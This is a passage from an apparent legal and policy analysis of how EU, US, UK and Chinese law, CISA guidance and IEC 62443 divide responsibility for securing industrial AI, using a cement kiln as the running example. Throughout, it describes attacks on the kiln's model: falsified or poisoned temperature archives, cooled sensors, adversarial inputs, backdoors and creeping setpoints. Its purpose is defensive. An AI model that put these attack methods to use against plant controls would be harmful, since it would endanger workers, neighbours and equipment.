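The answer may change if the plant has an independent device that measures the gas and switches off the filter's high voltage in time. The AI's failure would then waste fuel and stop production but not normally endanger anyone. So the product's classification may depend on equipment that another company installed, and the developer needs to ask about that equipment before deciding.

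An assessment should also consider the worst output an attacker could choose. The model's ordinary errors may be small and cancel out over a day, but an attacker could hold the fan low for hours. Article 6(1b) does not limit the causes of failure, so a provider that considers only ordinary errors may wrongly decide that its AI is harmless.

AI that could ruin the kiln's lining is harder to classify. The Act's general definition of a safety component covers danger to persons or property, but 6(1b) refers only to "health and safety". If a fault could destroy the lining without endangering anyone, a literal reading of 6(1a) and 6(1b) leaves the AI outside the definition, even though a ruined lining is the kiln operator's most likely large loss.

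Even if the kiln's AI is a safety component, it is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the outside assessment is also required. The Machinery Regulation requires that assessment for only a few kinds of machine and component, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. A fuel optimiser does not ensure a safety function, and a cement kiln is not on the list. The kiln's AI is therefore probably not high-risk, although nobody has yet tested the new paragraphs in court.

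Other industrial AI is easier to classify under the tests. A camera that looks for scratches on shaver parts does quality control with no bearing on safety. A model that stops a robot when a person comes near has a safety function, and is probably high-risk if it keeps learning. A camera that checks brake discs for cracks falls between these two cases, because it does quality control but a missed crack could kill somebody.

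### When another company becomes the provider

Article 25 sets out who is responsible for a high-risk system that changes after its sale. A distributor, deployer or other company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's purpose. A developer that described its yearly retraining in the assessment can therefore retrain without repeating the assessment. If a waterworks retrains the model in a way the developer did not plan for, it may become the provider and have to meet all of Article 15's requirements.

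Suppose an integrator buys a model designed to forecast water demand so that a waterworks can buy cheaper electricity. The integrator then uses the forecasts to control the chlorine dose automatically. By changing the model's purpose in this way, the integrator becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it did not train the model and may not know how the model fails.

Article 25(2) requires the first provider to help. The Omnibus spells out what this includes:

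- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess whether the system complies
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

This is roughly what a new provider needs in order to check a model for weaknesses to attack. The Omnibus also made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine of up to €15m or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower figure applies.

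However, the first provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its AI into a high-risk system. The demand forecaster's developer could say so in one sentence of its licence, and the integrator would have to manage without the documentation. This is fair to a developer that never meant its model to control anything, but a developer could routinely add the sentence to every licence. An integrator should look for this sentence before buying, because it may be unable to complete its assessment without the developer's help.

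Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. A cloud host supplies a service, so the provider would normally need an agreement with it. The provider remains responsible for the whole system, so the agreement does not make the host answerable for the model.

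Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence do not need an agreement. This protects volunteers who give software away, but it also means that no supplier has promised anything about the software. Under Article 25, a provider that trusts a popular library without checking it, as many analysts in the 2020 interviews did, takes on the whole risk.

The exception does not cover general-purpose AI models. A provider that builds on a freely downloadable language model still needs a written agreement with the model's developer, which may be hard to get if the two companies have no other dealings. The Act is less clear about whether the exception covers a free model with a narrow purpose, such as forecasting from sensor readings, because such a model might count as a "component".

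### AI in machinery

Articles 9, 10, 15 and 25 of the AI Act no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Annex I of the Act has two sections. For products in Section A, the Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside the product's own safety law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and the product's own law is supposed to cover the rest. The Omnibus removed machinery from Section A and added the Machinery Regulation to Section B.

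Article 6(1) still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk. The new paragraphs 6(1a) and 6(1b) are not on the list of provisions that apply to Section B, but they explain a term that Article 6(1) uses, so ignoring them would make little sense.

The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply in place of the AI Act's requirements. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. They must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, including the duty to resist attack, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until technical standards exist for the new requirements, machine makers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

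The Omnibus does not require the Commission to reflect Article 25. The Machinery Regulation already gives the manufacturer's duties to a company that substantially modifies a machine, but the Commission does not have to copy Article 25's duties to hand over documentation and make written agreements with suppliers. A robot maker that buys a vision model from a small developer may have to show that the model resists attack and have no right under either law to the information it needs.

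In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation sets rules on attacks that apply from 20 January 2027. Where appropriate to the risks, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that would lead to a hazardous situation. Connecting a remote device to a machine must not create a hazard. For control systems that learn, the manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions, and nothing the machine learns may change them in a dangerous way. These rules apply whether or not the AI is high-risk.

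For the kiln, these rules come closest to a legal duty to cap setpoints. If a hostile command from the cloud could cause an explosion, the maker of a new kiln must prevent that, and a limit in the controller is an obvious way to do it. However, the regulation mainly covers injury, so it gives much weaker grounds for demanding a cap that would only protect the kiln's lining.

The regulation also covers new machines, but the cement plant may have bought its kiln 20 years ago. Adding the AI brings the old kiln under the regulation only if the change is a substantial modification, meaning it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain further protective measures. The company that made the change then counts as the kiln's manufacturer under the regulation. That could be the integrator or the plant operator, and they should settle which before they connect the AI.

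### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", which means hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It applies to ordinary products as well as high-risk ones. It covers the kiln's controller even if the AI Act does not apply to the kiln's AI.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer has to assess the product's cybersecurity risks and take them into account from planning to maintenance. It must sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and in a secure default configuration. The product must also control access, protect data and commands from tampering, and limit the harm an incident can do. The manufacturer has to check components made by others with due diligence, including open-source software. This duty partly makes up for the open-source exception in Article 25 of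 the AI Act.

The manufacturer has to keep fixing vulnerabilities after the sale for at least five years, unless the product is likely to be used for less time. The recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act say that industrial control systems often stay in use much longer and should be supported for longer. They also say that automatic updates may be unsuitable in industrial settings, where an update could interrupt operations. The manufacturer still has to provide the update promptly, but the plant can choose when to install it.

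The maker of a product tailored to one business customer may depart from the secure default configuration or charge for security updates if the customer explicitly agrees. An operator that orders a controller built specially for its kiln should check whether it has agreed to give up free updates.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The duty depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the product, so an attack that everyone mistakes for drift will go unreported.

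The Cyber Resilience Act may not cover the kiln's AI, because the AI runs in the cloud. The Act covers remote data processing only if the product's manufacturer designed the software, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. An independent company developed the kiln's AI, and the controller can run the kiln without it. If the automation vendor sold the same AI as a built-in function of its controller, the Act would cover both, and the vendor would have to secure the cloud software as well as the controller in the plant.

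Cloud services outside the Cyber Resilience Act may come under the EU's network security directive (NIS2) if the provider is at least medium-sized. NIS2 regulates how companies manage their own security but does not set requirements for each model they sell.

### Can this Act stand in for Article 15?

The Omnibus added Article 42(3) to the AI Act. Under this rule, a high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions in that Act automatically counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act has contained nearly the same rule since 2024.

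The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the shortcut covers cybersecurity, while accuracy and robustness stay under Article 15. The AI Act lists poisoning and adversarial inputs under cybersecurity, although machine-learning researchers usually treat resistance to adversarial inputs as a kind of robustness. A provider can therefore use the shortcut for these attacks, which are specific to AI.

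This would be a serious gap if the Cyber Resilience Act covered only ordinary intrusion, and its list of essential requirements largely reads that way. Access control and protection against tampering would help against someone who alters data inside the product, but not much against a patch in front of a camera or a thermometer that somebody has deliberately cooled, because the product processes those inputs as its designer intended.

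A recital in the Cyber Resilience Act also states that the risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities, "such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks". A recital does not create a duty by itself, but it guides how courts read the binding text. Article 12 allows the shortcut only if the product's declaration of conformity, a formal statement by the manufacturer, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

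Taylor Wessing's summary says that a product qualifies if it meets the essential requirements, but leaves out the condition about the declaration. A provider that followed the summary might encrypt its links, close unused ports and publish a contact for reporting bugs, but never test whether an attacker could fool the model. That would not be enough under the wording of Article 12.

So the shortcut covers attacks on models, and a provider that uses it properly must still test for them. Whether providers run these tests depends on what evidence the authorities accept in a declaration. For AI in water, gas or electricity supply, the provider normally does its own conformity assessment, so outsiders might not examine the evidence until something has gone wrong.

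Rules written for software also fit models imperfectly. The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. It bans products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, but "exploitable" covers only what an adversary could use effectively under practical operating conditions. Without that limit, the ban would keep nearly all neural networks off the market, because most have some inputs that fool them. A developer would have to show that an attack that works in a laboratory would not work in the plant.

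Manufacturers should provide security updates separately from changes in function where technically feasible, but retraining a model to resist an attack usually also changes its answers to ordinary inputs. The operator would then have to test the retrained model almost as carefully as a new one.

Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery, so there is no direct requirement for the shortcut in Article 42(3) to satisfy. According to the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, complying with that Act could make it easier to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements on tampering and control systems, but the manufacturer has to demonstrate the overlap.

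### Less duplication or a gap in protection?

The EU justifies the 2026 changes mainly as a way to reduce duplication. Before them, the maker of a robot with an AI safety function faced the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act, all of which covered attacks on its control system. Overlapping assessments do not make a robot proportionally safer, and they take up time that engineers could spend testing the model. Machinery authorities also know more about presses and robots than a general AI regulator does.

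The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules for Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for Annex I from August 2027 to August 2028. According to the Omnibus, the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready, so companies would have had to comply before they knew what the rules required.

But plants are installing AI now, and systems sold during the delay can benefit from the grace period, so the delay's effects may last much longer than 12 or 16 months. This objection is stronger for a waterworks than for a machine maker, which must deal with malicious attempts under the Machinery Regulation from January 2027 anyway.

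Article 6(1a) exempts less industrial AI than it first appears to. The Act's original definition of a safety component already required a safety function or a dangerous failure, so it never covered a harmless optimiser. The change seems to remove only AI whose failure would damage property but not harm people. That is a real loss of protection for a cement company, but a large company can bargain with its suppliers about damage to its own kiln. Article 6(1b) still protects workers and neighbours, who have no chance to bargain.

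The omission of Article 25 from the machinery rules is harder to defend. Machine makers often buy AI from specialists, and they cannot show that a model resists attack without knowing how its developer trained and tested it. The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent requirement for the developer to hand over that information. The Commission must keep the protection consistent with the AI Act, but its new powers concern health and safety requirements for the AI itself, so it may be unable to impose duties on a machine maker's suppliers. For now, machine makers will have to secure the information by contract.

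The Commission could also reduce the requirements for Section A products, such as pressure equipment. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where other safety laws give equal or better protection, and in those areas it can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. How well protection against attacks on models is maintained will depend on whether the Commission treats a general rule about reliable control systems as equivalent to Article 15.

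### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

The United States has no general federal law that requires suppliers to make industrial AI resist attack. CISA's guidance is voluntary, and federal workplace safety law mainly binds employers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about its security. A developer would take a legal risk if it advertised its kiln model as "tested against manipulation" without testing it, but it would have no specific duty to test if it made no claim.

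The UK relies on older and broader duties. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, anyone who designs, makes or supplies equipment for use at work must ensure that it is safe, as far as is reasonably practicable. This plausibly covers a controller that accepts dangerous commands. It is less clear that it covers a model on a cloud server, because the duty applies to "articles" and Parliament did not write the Act with software in mind. The UK's 2022 law on the security of connected products applies to consumer goods, not industrial controllers. The government's 2025 code of practice on the cyber security of AI covers attacks such as poisoning, but it is voluntary.

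China imposes more binding duties on suppliers than either of the other two countries, although they mostly concern ordinary cybersecurity. Under its Cybersecurity Law, suppliers of network products must fix security flaws, tell users and the authorities about them, and maintain the product's security for a set period. Rules from 2021 give them two days to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry. Some fast industrial controllers also need security certification or testing before sale. The kiln's vendor might need to have its controller certified or tested in China, but this would not show whether the AI that sends setpoints to the controller can be fooled.

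## What must the plant operator do?

Many plant operators already have binding cybersecurity duties, but whether a plant has them depends largely on what it makes. Most of the EU's new duties on suppliers start in 2027 or 2028. The laws contain little about attacks on AI models. Nine government agencies published the most specific advice on the subject in December 2025, but it is not binding.

### Which factories NIS2 covers

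The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in certain sectors. It generally applies to medium-sized and larger companies, meaning those with at least 50 staff, or with more than €10m in both annual turnover and total assets. A company usually has to count the staff, turnover and assets of its whole group, so a cement plant with 40 workers may be large enough if a multinational owns it.

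The manufacturing list covers medical devices, electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, vehicles and other transport equipment. Other entries cover food, chemicals, medicines, oil refining, drinking water and waste management. Cement, steel, glass and paper are not on the list.

The kiln's operator may still come under NIS2 through the chemicals entry, which covers companies that manufacture "substances". Clinker is a substance under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. The entry also covers companies that produce "articles" from substances, which, read literally, could include a furniture factory.

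Germany applies the entry more narrowly. Von Bockum writes in *When digital security meets chemicals law* that the German law covers many manufacturers and importers that have to register substances under REACH. Clinker is exempt from registration, so a German cement plant has a good argument that the entry doesn't apply to it, unless it has to register something else, such as the dust it collects from its kiln.

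Some cement plants use the kiln's waste heat to drive a turbine, and NIS2 may also cover them as electricity producers. Burning shredded tyres would not bring the plant under NIS2 as a waste manager, because waste management is not its main business.

NIS2 takes effect through national laws, which can be stricter than the directive. In Germany, the duties have applied since 6 December 2025, and the legislature expected them to cover about 30,000 additional organisations, according to the law firm GvW's *Fact Sheet NIS 2* (2026). In 2026, some other countries were still late in adopting their laws. A company with plants in several countries may therefore have different duties at each plant, even if all the plants use the same AI.

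### What NIS2 requires

If NIS2 covers the cement plant because of its turbine, Article 21 requires the company to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect the systems it uses for its operations, including a rented AI. The measures should reflect the state of the art, their cost, the company's size, and the likelihood and severity of an incident. The table applies some of the required measures to the kiln.

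| Required measure | A reasonable application to the kiln's AI |
|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Work out the worst setpoints an attacker could send |
| Access control | Limit who can edit the temperature archive |
| Business continuity | Keep a clean backup of the archive and a way to run without the AI |
| Supply-chain security | Examine how the AI's supplier develops and secures it |
| Assessment of effectiveness | Test whether the other measures work |

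The right-hand column is an interpretation, because Article 21 does not mention attacks on models. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Someone who lowers the archived temperature readings clearly compromises the integrity of data. Cooling the thermometer itself is a less clear case, because the system then records and transmits the reading correctly. The better view is that the attacker has still compromised the integrity of the service that sets the fuel, although the operator could argue that no incident occurred. Article 21 also requires the operator to protect the systems' physical environment.

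For supply-chain security, the operator must consider the vulnerabilities of each direct supplier and the quality of its products and security practices. But if the operator buys the AI from the automation vendor, the developer who trained the model is an indirect supplier, and the operator may learn about that developer only through the vendor.

The company's management body must approve the security measures, oversee them and take training. Its members can be held liable if the company breaches Article 21, and national law determines what that liability involves. Directors cannot sensibly approve a risk plan for the cement plant without knowing that an outside AI can change the fuel feed, so this duty gives them a personal reason to ask about such access.

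A company must report a significant incident, meaning one that has caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. It has 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must then send a final report within a month of that notification, or a progress report if the incident is still going on.

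The early warning has to indicate whether the company *suspects* a malicious cause. This is a lower bar than the Cyber Resilience Act sets for the vendor, which reports only if it has reliable evidence that someone exploited its product. The kiln's operator might therefore have to report falsified temperatures before anyone knows how the attacker gained access to them. Since an incident only has to be capable of causing severe loss, falsified records could be reportable even if the developer noticed them before retraining.

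The final report must give the likely threat or root cause. If the model was poisoned, the operator would need the developer's training records within that month. NIS2 requires the operator to report but does not give it a right to those records. Reporting does not in itself increase the operator's liability.

For manufacturers that NIS2 classes as "important" rather than "essential", national law must set a maximum fine of at least €7m or 1.4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities normally investigate these companies only after signs of a breach, so they might not examine the cement plant's measures until the kiln has failed.

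### Changes under discussion

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would amend NIS2 to clarify the chemicals entry and exclude electricity producers with a capacity of 1 megawatt or less. The cement plant could no longer have these duties if its turbine were that small, but a typical waste-heat turbine is larger.

Companies covered by NIS2 have sent their suppliers many different questionnaires asking for similar information. Under the proposal, the European Commission would also issue guidelines on the questionnaires' detail, structure and format. At present, the kiln's developer might answer 30 customers' questions about passwords without anyone asking how it checks training records. A common form could fix this if it included that question, but if it didn't, every customer could end up omitting it.

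Companies could obtain a certificate of their overall cybersecurity and use it to show compliance. Authorities could not then carry out further security audits on the matters it covers, but the company would remain responsible for complying. The certificate would be less useful for the kiln if the auditor checked the cloud login but not what the AI could do to the machinery.

*Easing the NIS2 Burden*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, concludes that the proposal does not materially change the core risk-management duties. As of September 2026, the proposal still needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, according to the security company Bright Defense's *NIS2 Addresses EU Compliance Gaps* (2026). *New EU Cybersecurity Package* (Karniyevich, 2026) reports that the Commission aims for a political agreement by early 2027, after which countries would have a year to change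 their laws.

A proposal separate from the AI regulation that took effect in July would let companies report incidents through a single EU entry point. It is part of a wider package on digital rules. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that it had agreed its position on simpler cyber reporting rules, among other changes (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Until a final law takes effect, the operator has to follow the existing national procedure.

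### Using high-risk AI

The AI Act's duties on deployers, the companies that use an AI system professionally, are mainly in Article 26 and apply only to high-risk systems. The kiln's AI is probably not high-risk, but the model that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks probably is. From 2 December 2027, the waterworks would have to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
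- make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months

The plant operator must report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI in the workplace.

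These duties leave gaps in protection against attacks. "Input data" means the data the system uses to produce its output, so the duty covers today's chlorine readings but not the historical records the developer uses for retraining. The waterworks would have to protect those records under NIS2 instead. Six months of logs may also be too little to investigate an attacker who alters records slowly over a year.

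Human oversight requires the person on duty to be able to recognise a problem and have the authority to stop the AI. That person does not have to approve every dose, but a night-shift worker who must telephone a manager before stopping the AI cannot do the job.

The grace period for older systems applies to deployers as well as providers. If the waterworks installs its model in November 2027, it may not have these duties until the design changes significantly. The deployer's duties in Article 26, like the provider's duties, do not apply directly to AI in machinery.

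Workplace law fills part of the gap. Under the EU's 2009 directive on work equipment, an employer must provide equipment that workers can use safely and choose control systems that allow for the faults it can expect. The directive applies to the kiln whether or not its AI is high-risk. An employer that knows a cloud service can turn down the exhaust fan would struggle to argue that it could not expect a dangerous command.

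### Rules for operators in the United States

The United States regulates cybersecurity sector by sector, and most manufacturers have no general federal duty to secure their production systems.

| Sector | Main federal cybersecurity rules for operators |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Mandatory standards for owners and operators of the high-voltage grid and larger power stations |
| Nuclear power | Protection of computers important to safety, security and emergency response |
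| Pipelines | Transportation Security Administration directives for the most critical oil and gas pipelines, first issued after the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack |
| Ports and some waterfront plants | Coast Guard rules since July 2025, with cybersecurity plans due by July 2027 |
| Drinking water | Risk assessments and emergency plans for systems that serve more than 3,300 people |
| Chemicals | A site-security programme with cybersecurity requirements, which lapsed in July 2023 |
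| Most other manufacturing, including cement | No general rule |

These rules mostly cover matters such as access and recovery. None sets a test for whether an attacker can fool a model. A power station that meets the grid standards may therefore have a well-guarded control network but an AI that nobody has tested against altered readings.

A plant's location, customers and ownership can also create duties. A cement plant with a dock that receives foreign cargo ships may come under the Coast Guard rules. A factory that supplies the military may have to meet security requirements in its contracts, although these mainly protect confidential information. Companies listed on a US stock exchange have to disclose material cyber incidents to investors, usually within four business days of deciding that they are material.

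A 2022 law will require many critical infrastructure companies to report major incidents within 72 hours once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for that rule and moved its target to May 2026, so operators need to check the rule's status and whether it covers them.

As in Europe, safety law may apply where cybersecurity law does not. Federal mine-safety law requires US cement plant operators to protect workers from many physical hazards. A chemical plant with large quantities of certain dangerous substances must review changes to its process technology and equipment before making them. Connecting an AI to the controls would normally require such a review, which could cover hostile commands as well as faults.

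### The December 2025 principles

The guidance that CISA issued with agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK is much more relevant to the kiln. Before adopting AI, an operator should consider whether it can maintain an AI system and whether an established technology would do the job instead.

CISA illustrates this with a fictional plan to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. The plan lists only one risk, that a wrong prediction leads the plant to replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be much more expensive, and an attacker might want to cause one. An operator who copied the example would need to add the risks of missed failures and of attacks.

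If the operator goes ahead, it should agree with its suppliers on who does what. CISA also wants senior leaders, plant engineers and security staff to take part, partly to avoid confusion about who is responsible after an incident. At the kiln, this would mean deciding in advance who checks the archive before retraining and who can order the AI to be disconnected at night.

Testing should start on purpose-built equipment, then move to more realistic systems outside production, including real hardware. The AI should run in the plant only after enough of this testing. No cement company has a spare kiln for experiments, so the operator would have to connect a spare controller to a simulated kiln. It could then test whether the controller rejects an extreme fuel setpoint. The simulation would be less reliable for predicting how much heat the kiln's lining can survive.

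Operators should keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and record the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. Without a separate identity, an investigator might not be able to tell whether the AI or a member of staff raised a kiln's fuel setpoint. The logs should also be inaccessible to anyone who controls the AI. Otherwise, an intruder who takes control of it could change both the setpoint and the record of the change.

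CISA advises operators to watch for abnormal behaviour and to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose a detector checks the kiln every five minutes and raises a false alarm 0.5 per cent of the time. It makes 105,120 checks a year, so staff would see about 526 false alarms, or ten a week. If there were one real attack a year, staff might well have stopped paying attention to the alarms before it happened. Acting only on several alarms in a row would reduce the number of false alarms, but give the attacker more time.

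The advice to limit active control without a human in the loop also needs some interpretation. If the kiln's AI sends setpoints every five minutes, a person approving each one would do so 96 times in an eight-hour shift, and would probably stop thinking about them. CISA suggests using safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors to decide when a person must step in. The AI could then make small changes alone, while staff approve large changes and any that would take the total change over a set limit. Without the limit on total change, an attacker could reach a dangerous setpoint in small steps.

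The plant also needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and thresholds for when to do so. CISA warns that staff can lose the skills for this if they rely on AI. It recommends training them to check the AI against other evidence, including their own senses. It also recommends that the incident response plan cover attacks on the AI and ways to bypass it. For the kiln, the plan should also cover what to do with the model after an attack, because restoring a backup doesn't help if the attacker had already poisoned the records used to train that version.

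CISA warns that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, partly because they tend to invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means preventing physical harm to people or property. A language model could summarise the kiln's shift notes, but it should not decide whether the carbon monoxide level is safe or whether to override the device that switches off the dust filter.

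This warning is not mainly about predictive models like the kiln's, but CISA also doubts that AI in general is reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. Whether choosing the exhaust fan's setpoint is such a decision depends, as it does under the AI Act, on whether the plant has an independent gas detector and shut-off.

### Where the advice is hard to follow

The principles are explicitly voluntary, so an operator under pressure to save fuel can ignore them without penalty. But they may influence how authorities interpret binding duties. NIS2 requires measures that take account of the state of the art, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security co-wrote the principles and supervises companies under the German law, so a German operator who ignored them would at least need a good explanation.

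The agencies wrote their guidance for critical infrastructure, and the operators of a cement plant or biscuit factory may not see their sites that way. Much of the advice works in any factory, since a robot can injure someone whether or not the country depends on what the factory makes. But the guidance assumes an organisation with a security chief, AI experts and test equipment, so it suits smaller operators less well. Among the named companies that contributed to it, only BP mainly runs industrial plants, and the others sell technology or security products.

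CISA prefers plants to push data out to an AI without giving it lasting access to the OT network. This works for a model that predicts when a pump will fail, but the kiln's AI has to send setpoints back. The operator could have staff enter them by hand or allow a narrow return channel that carries only two numbers, one for fuel and one for the fan. The channel keeps most of the savings but still leaves a route for an attacker.

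The most serious difficulty is that operators are supposed to understand when their AI can fail, but may be unable to inspect it. The kiln's model runs on someone else's server, and its developer may treat the details as a trade secret. Even with full access, the operator might not understand a neural network's weights. CISA acknowledges that these models are often opaque, and considers it an open question whether tools for explaining them are adequate for OT.

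Operators can get around some of this by testing the model from outside. They can feed it old readings with one temperature lowered and see how much its fuel setting rises. This would show whether the model relies too much on one sensor, but it probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor that needs a rare combination of readings. Operators shouldn't be responsible for finding such a backdoor, because only the developer can examine the training. They can still be responsible for limiting what the model does if it has one.

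### A plant with no AI specialist

A small factory might have one control engineer and an outside IT company. If it has fewer than 50 staff and no large parent, it will usually fall outside NIS2, but that doesn't make its machines any safer. Telling its engineer to evaluate adversarial robustness would achieve little beyond getting a form signed.

The engineer can do several useful things without knowing how a neural network works. The most urgent is to find out whether the AI can change anything in the plant, by asking the integrator and then checking the controller's settings. If nobody can explain the connection, the plant should limit the AI to giving advice until somebody can. The plant will lose some efficiency, but staff who enter the values themselves may notice a strange one.

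If the AI controls a machine, the engineer can ask the integrator to put limits in the controller and then try to exceed them during a planned shutdown. A small cement plant can check the process independently with a second thermometer and the clinker samples it already takes.

Practising a return to conventional control costs little. Staff could disconnect the AI for one shift every few months, note how long the change takes and see whether anything unexpected stops working. This also keeps their skills current. They should do it at a quiet time with an experienced person present, because a badly run exercise could damage the kiln.

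For retraining, the engineer can keep a dated copy of the records sent to the developer, stored where the plant's usual accounts cannot alter it. Without an AI specialist, the engineer could then use a spreadsheet to check whether last year's temperatures have changed since the last copy. This would catch the archive attack described earlier, but not a thermometer that was wrong from the start.

Even this may be too much to ask of a small plant, which bought the AI because it lacked expertise. A developer can spread the cost of a specialist over many customers, which is a good argument for making the developer test the model.

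The plant's staff know things no supplier can find out from a distance, for example that the lining is thin near the burner, that a thermometer has been unreliable since its last repair, or that a maintenance crew is working beside the dust filter today. They are also the ones who can take the kiln off AI control within minutes. A developer in another country who sees an odd reading may not even know whom to call.

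This argument supports a limited duty for the operator, which is to know its process, monitor it independently and be ready to run without the AI. Being able to shut down the AI helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and a well-designed attack may look like normal operation. Shutting down the whole kiln can also do damage, because a hot kiln that stops turning may bend. The operator cannot take over the developer's job of finding out how the model can be fooled, and a plant with one engineer should not be expected to.

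## How do technical standards divide the work?

The laws on suppliers and plant operators rarely specify which company does which job at a particular plant, but technical standards go into more detail. Following them is usually voluntary, although a contract can make them binding. A supplier that follows a harmonised standard (one written to support an EU law) can normally presume that it complies with the matching part of that law.

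The main security standard for industrial control systems, IEC 62443, contains almost nothing specific to AI. The main European standard on AI security covers poisoning and adversarial attacks, but it was written for all kinds of AI, so it does not deal with controllers or setpoints.

### Roles in IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a series of documents that the International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop together. They first wrote it for process plants, and it has since spread to buildings, medical devices and transport. ISA calls shared responsibility a founding principle of the series. The series names the parties and addresses separate documents to them, whereas the factory review appeals to "all the stakeholders".

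*Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from ISA's cybersecurity alliance (ISAGCA), describes four roles. The table matches them with the companies at the kiln.

| Role | At the kiln | Main work | Main parts of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset owner | Plant operator | Run a security programme, assess risks, buy secure products | 2-1 (2024), 3-2 (2020) |
| Integration service provider | Integrator | Design, install, configure, test and hand over | 2-4 (2018), 3-2, 3-3 |
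| Maintenance service provider | Whoever services the controls | Maintain the system and eventually decommission it | 2-4, 2-3 (2015) |
| Product supplier | Automation vendor | Develop secure products and support them | 4-1 (2018), 4-2 (2019), 3-3 (2013) |

The asset owner is ultimately accountable for operating the plant securely, but the vendor is still responsible for developing its product carefully. Under Part 4-1, the vendor has to work out how someone might attack its controller, deal with any problems before release, and revisit the analysis during the product's life. The asset owner has to ask for this when it buys, and it neglects part of its own job if it chooses a controller on price alone without checking how the vendor developed it.

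Certification can save the operator some of that checking, because independent bodies assess both products and vendors' development processes against the series. In the Plant Engineering article, Nigel Stanley says that if he made robots, he would want them assessed against IEC 62443 because the result includes a security level that customers can compare.

The kiln's model developer is harder to assign to one of the four roles because it runs the model in the cloud, and the roles date from a time when few plants used the cloud. If it sold software for the plant's own computers, it would be a product supplier. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), a specification on internet-connected industrial equipment, adds a fifth role, the cloud service provider, which provides infrastructure, platforms or software over the cloud.

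Both the developer and the cloud host fit that description, so an operator that reads "the cloud service provider shall" in a document needs to check which one the phrase refers to. The specification is also a stopgap, since IEC automatically withdraws documents of this type after four years and the committee is already revising the main series to account for connected equipment.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

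Part 3-2 requires the operator, usually with the integrator's help, to divide the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with common security needs. Conduits are groups of communication channels that connect zones, and they carry only approved traffic.

The kiln's controller, sensors and control-room screens might form one zone, and the data archive another. The gas detector that switches off the dust filter belongs in a separate safety zone, so an intruder in the control zone cannot easily disable it. A conduit carries measurements to the cloud service outside the plant and two setpoints back.

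The operator records the zones and conduits in a cybersecurity requirements specification, along with the threats and the chosen defences. This would help with the problem Michael Hoffman found in the SANS survey, where no single party documented whether an AI platform could send commands to the controls. At a plant that had followed Part 3-2, the specification would show any channel for such commands, and the operator would be accountable for that record.

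The series grades security by the attacker it is meant to withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers a deliberate attacker with simple means and general skills. Level 3 covers an attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems. Level 4 covers an attacker with the same means and knowledge, but with extended resources and high motivation.

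The operator sets a target security level for each zone. Each product has a capability level, which it can reach if someone installs and configures it properly. The finished plant has an achieved level, which may be lower. A controller capable of level 3 gives a kiln much less protection if the integrator leaves the default password in place.

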